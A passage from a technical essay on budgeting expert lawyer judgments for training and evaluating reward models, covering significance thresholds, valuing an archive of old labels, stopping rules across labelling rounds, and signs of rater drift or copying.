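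To compare two reward models, both can score 2,000 unlabelled pairs at almost no cost, and the lawyers then judge only the 400 or so on which the models disagree. This lowers the smallest significant gain from 4.4 points to 2.0 for the same expert time. However, these labels compare only those two models. They don't give either one's accuracy, and they are little use for judging a third.

The final test compares memos rather than reward models. For each of the 400 prompts, lawyers choose between the final policy's memo and the starting model's. The final policy has to win about 55% of these comparisons for the result to be significant. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for the sample size: detecting a true win rate of 50% plus δ with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² judgments. With 400 judgments, δ is 0.081, so the test has a 90% chance of detecting a true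 win rate of about 58%. Detecting a true win rate of 52% with the same probability would take about 6,600 judgments.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the policies are equally good. Lee recommends reporting such a comparison as underpowered, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks. With 400 items, a measured win rate of 52% is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 47% to 57%.

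### Three rounds and a rule for stopping

The mixed model has the best estimate and costs nothing extra, so the team trains a new policy against it, even though its lead over the archive isn't significant. Three rounds of labelling follow. Each has 600 judgments:

- 150 compare the newest policy with the previous one on random prompts.
- 420 compare pairs that a selection rule picks from the newest policy's memos.
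- 30 repeat pairs from the audit, with a different lawyer from last time.

The repeated pairs stay the same, so they show whether the panel's standard has changed. If it hasn't, about 84% of the answers should match the first ones, and ten or more mismatches out of 30 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

After each round, the team retrains the reward model with and without that round's labels and compares the two versions' accuracy on all the random pairs so far. It also trains a model on the fresh labels alone. The team writes down the following rules before the first round.

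| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The round added less than 1 point of accuracy | Stop buying training labels and move the rest to the final test |
| Fresh labels alone do as well as both | Switch to fresh labels only |
| The archive alone does as well as both | Raise the archive's weight and check again after the next round |
| The newest policy wins 60 or fewer of its 150 comparisons | Go back to the previous policy and find the cause |
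| Ten or more of the 30 repeats don't match | Pause, and find out what changed in the panel |
| None of these | Buy the next round |

The first three rules use the best estimate instead of a significance test. After the first round there are 550 random pairs, and if the two models differ on a tenth of them, even a 2-point gain is not significant. A team that insisted on significance would therefore stop almost every time. The team can afford a wasted round, which costs about $4,500 at $90 an hour, so it makes sense to act on the more likely answer. If the team stops after the first round, the other 1,200 judgments go to the final test, which grows from 400 items to 1,600 and lowers the smallest significant win rate from 55% to about 52.5%.

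Going back to an older policy is a stronger step, and the team checks three times whether it is needed, so the threshold allows for repeated checks. With a 5% error rate at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Clinical trials deal with this by dividing the 5% among the planned checks. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that the 5% can be divided evenly among three checks or weighted toward early or late ones, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies the same method to evaluating models in batches. An even split gives the threshold of about 60 wins in 150. This threshold is a weak safeguard because it would catch a policy with a true win rate of 40% only about half the time.

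I expect the second switch, to fresh labels only, to be the most common. If the archive is worth 270 fresh labels, it makes up 40% of the information in the pilot, 21% after the first round and 11% after the third. By then, dropping it would lose little information and remove any unnoticed shift.

### The same plan with a clean archive and new kinds of memo

Now suppose the audit goes well. The lawyers still agree with each other 84% of the time and agree with the archive 83% of the time, and the 51 disagreements split 27 to 24 between shorter and longer memos. An archived label is then worth about 0.94 of a fresh one, and the whole archive is worth about 18,800 fresh labels.

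A reward model trained on the archive, without the audited pairs, matches the current lawyers on 80% of the audited pairs but on only 62% of the pilot pairs, which come from the new model's memos. The margin of error on this 18-point drop is under 7 points. The new memos may just be harder to tell apart, so the team should have moved 50 of its 100 second opinions to the pilot pairs. If the lawyers agree with each other about as often on those pairs as on the audited ones, the archive has a coverage problem. Lambert names the need for labels on the current model's own outputs as one of the two main challenges with preference data, and that need is clearest when the archive has a coverage problem.

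The archive keeps nearly full weight because nothing is wrong with its labels, so rechecking more of them would be a waste. All 1,800 remaining judgments go to the new model's memos, and the selection rule should favour whatever the archive lacks, such as tables of risks. The team might also prefer six rounds of 300 to three of 600, because the reward model's scores are least reliable on the memos the policy is moving towards. The rule about switching to fresh labels matters less here. The archive alone will probably fall behind fresh labels alone, but the two combined should stay ahead for much longer than in the first case.

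### The same plan after a change of instructions

In the third version, the company changed its instructions in June. The old instructions told raters to mark down any memo that recommended a course of action, and the new ones require a recommendation. The panel agrees with the archive on 64% of audited pairs. If we treat the disagreement as random error, each archived label is worth 0.17 of a fresh one, and the whole archive is worth 3,400 fresh labels.

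That figure is misleading because the disagreements are concentrated in pairs where only one memo makes a recommendation. Agreement is 30% in the 100 audited pairs of this kind and 81% in the other 200. This suggests that about 6,700 of the archived labels come from a group that is mostly wrong, while the other 13,300 or so are nearly as good as before and worth about 11,000 fresh labels if their errors are random. The team should remove the first group from training and keep the rest. Giving the whole archive a low weight would waste the good labels and still let in some of the bad ones.

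It could also reverse the 6,700 labels, which would raise agreement from 30% to 70%. But the remaining 30% would probably be pairs where one memo was so much better that the recommendation didn't matter, rather than random errors, and reversing those would teach the model that a recommendation excuses bad law.

A better way to save the old pairs is to have a model relabel them under the new instructions. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) did something similar with HH-RLHF, replacing the human labels with ones based on safety rules and comparing reward models trained on the old and new labels. The company can check the model's labels against the 100 affected pairs in the audit, which current lawyers have already judged. If the model agrees with the lawyers about 80% of the time, its labels are nearly as good as a second lawyer's, though with only 100 pairs the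 margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If it agrees much less often, the first round should go to new pairs in which one memo makes a recommendation and the other doesn't.

### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The team keeps trying settings on the same test items | Accuracy on those items rises, but new policies don't win on new prompts |
| Lawyers can see the archived answers | Agreement with the archive is higher than the panel's own accuracy allows |
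| Instructions change between rounds | Repeated pairs stop matching from one date onwards |
| Standards rise gradually | More memos fail an "acceptable" question, but choices between them stay the same |
| Lawyers rush | Median time falls and the longer memo wins more often |
| A lawyer favours one side of the screen | Answers change when the two memos swap places |

The first failure is easy to commit without noticing. Suppose the team tries 20 settings that make no real difference, and each resulting model differs from the original on a fifth of the 400 pilot pairs. If chance affects each model independently, the best will appear to gain about 4 points. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this problem in a much longer search, with 200 rounds of up to eight proposals each. Under ordinary methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought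 no real improvement. Their own method accepted no false improvements. It required stronger evidence as the search went on, and the system proposing changes learned only whether each one had been accepted.

Reuse is sometimes less harmful than this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a review that found little severe overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to the same leaderboard. But chance affects scores on a 400-item test much more than on a large one. One person should hold the test prompts, and the rest of the team should hear only the decision.

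For the second failure, the audit gives a limit. If a single current label is 91% accurate, the panel can't agree with even a perfect archive more than about 91% of the time, so a higher figure suggests that the lawyers are copying. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested for passages from community discussions. Their majority verdicts included 81% to 87% of the suggested labels, compared with 40% when other workers saw no suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster. Lawyers may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but hiding the old answer takes no extra expert time.

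Instructions often change midway because people find out what they want by judging examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. It is better to let this happen before the audit. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used several small pilots to refine its instructions before the main collection. A two-hour session with all five lawyers would use ten expert hours, or 120 judgments, which the company could take from the last round. If the instructions still have to change later, the labels from before the change become a second archive, and the company should audit the affected topics again.

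Gradual changes are harder to see, and they affect some questions more than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena became steadily harsher about models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The voters were members of the public, not experts, but the result favours training on comparisons and being careful with any separate question about acceptability.

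The drift can also look like progress. In a study by Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, usually a few weeks apart. The team tuned its selection of ideas to the first ratings, but the apparent improvement in the second wave vanished after a correction for drift. To measure drift, the team had each researcher rate the same idea from their own field in both waves. Those ratings rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. The gain was therefore too small to distinguish from drift, though the study doesn't prove that standards drifted. The company's plan avoids this problem in its main measure because the lawyers see the old and new policies' memos side by side in the same week.

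Some inconsistency is normal and no reason to pause. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases over several sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, most often on the hardest cases. Models trained on the least consistent people's answers made more errors, and those errors grew over time. Mismatches on the company's repeated pairs are probably noise if they are spread over hard cases, but if nearly all of them favour the same kind of memo, the team should stop and ask the lawyers why.
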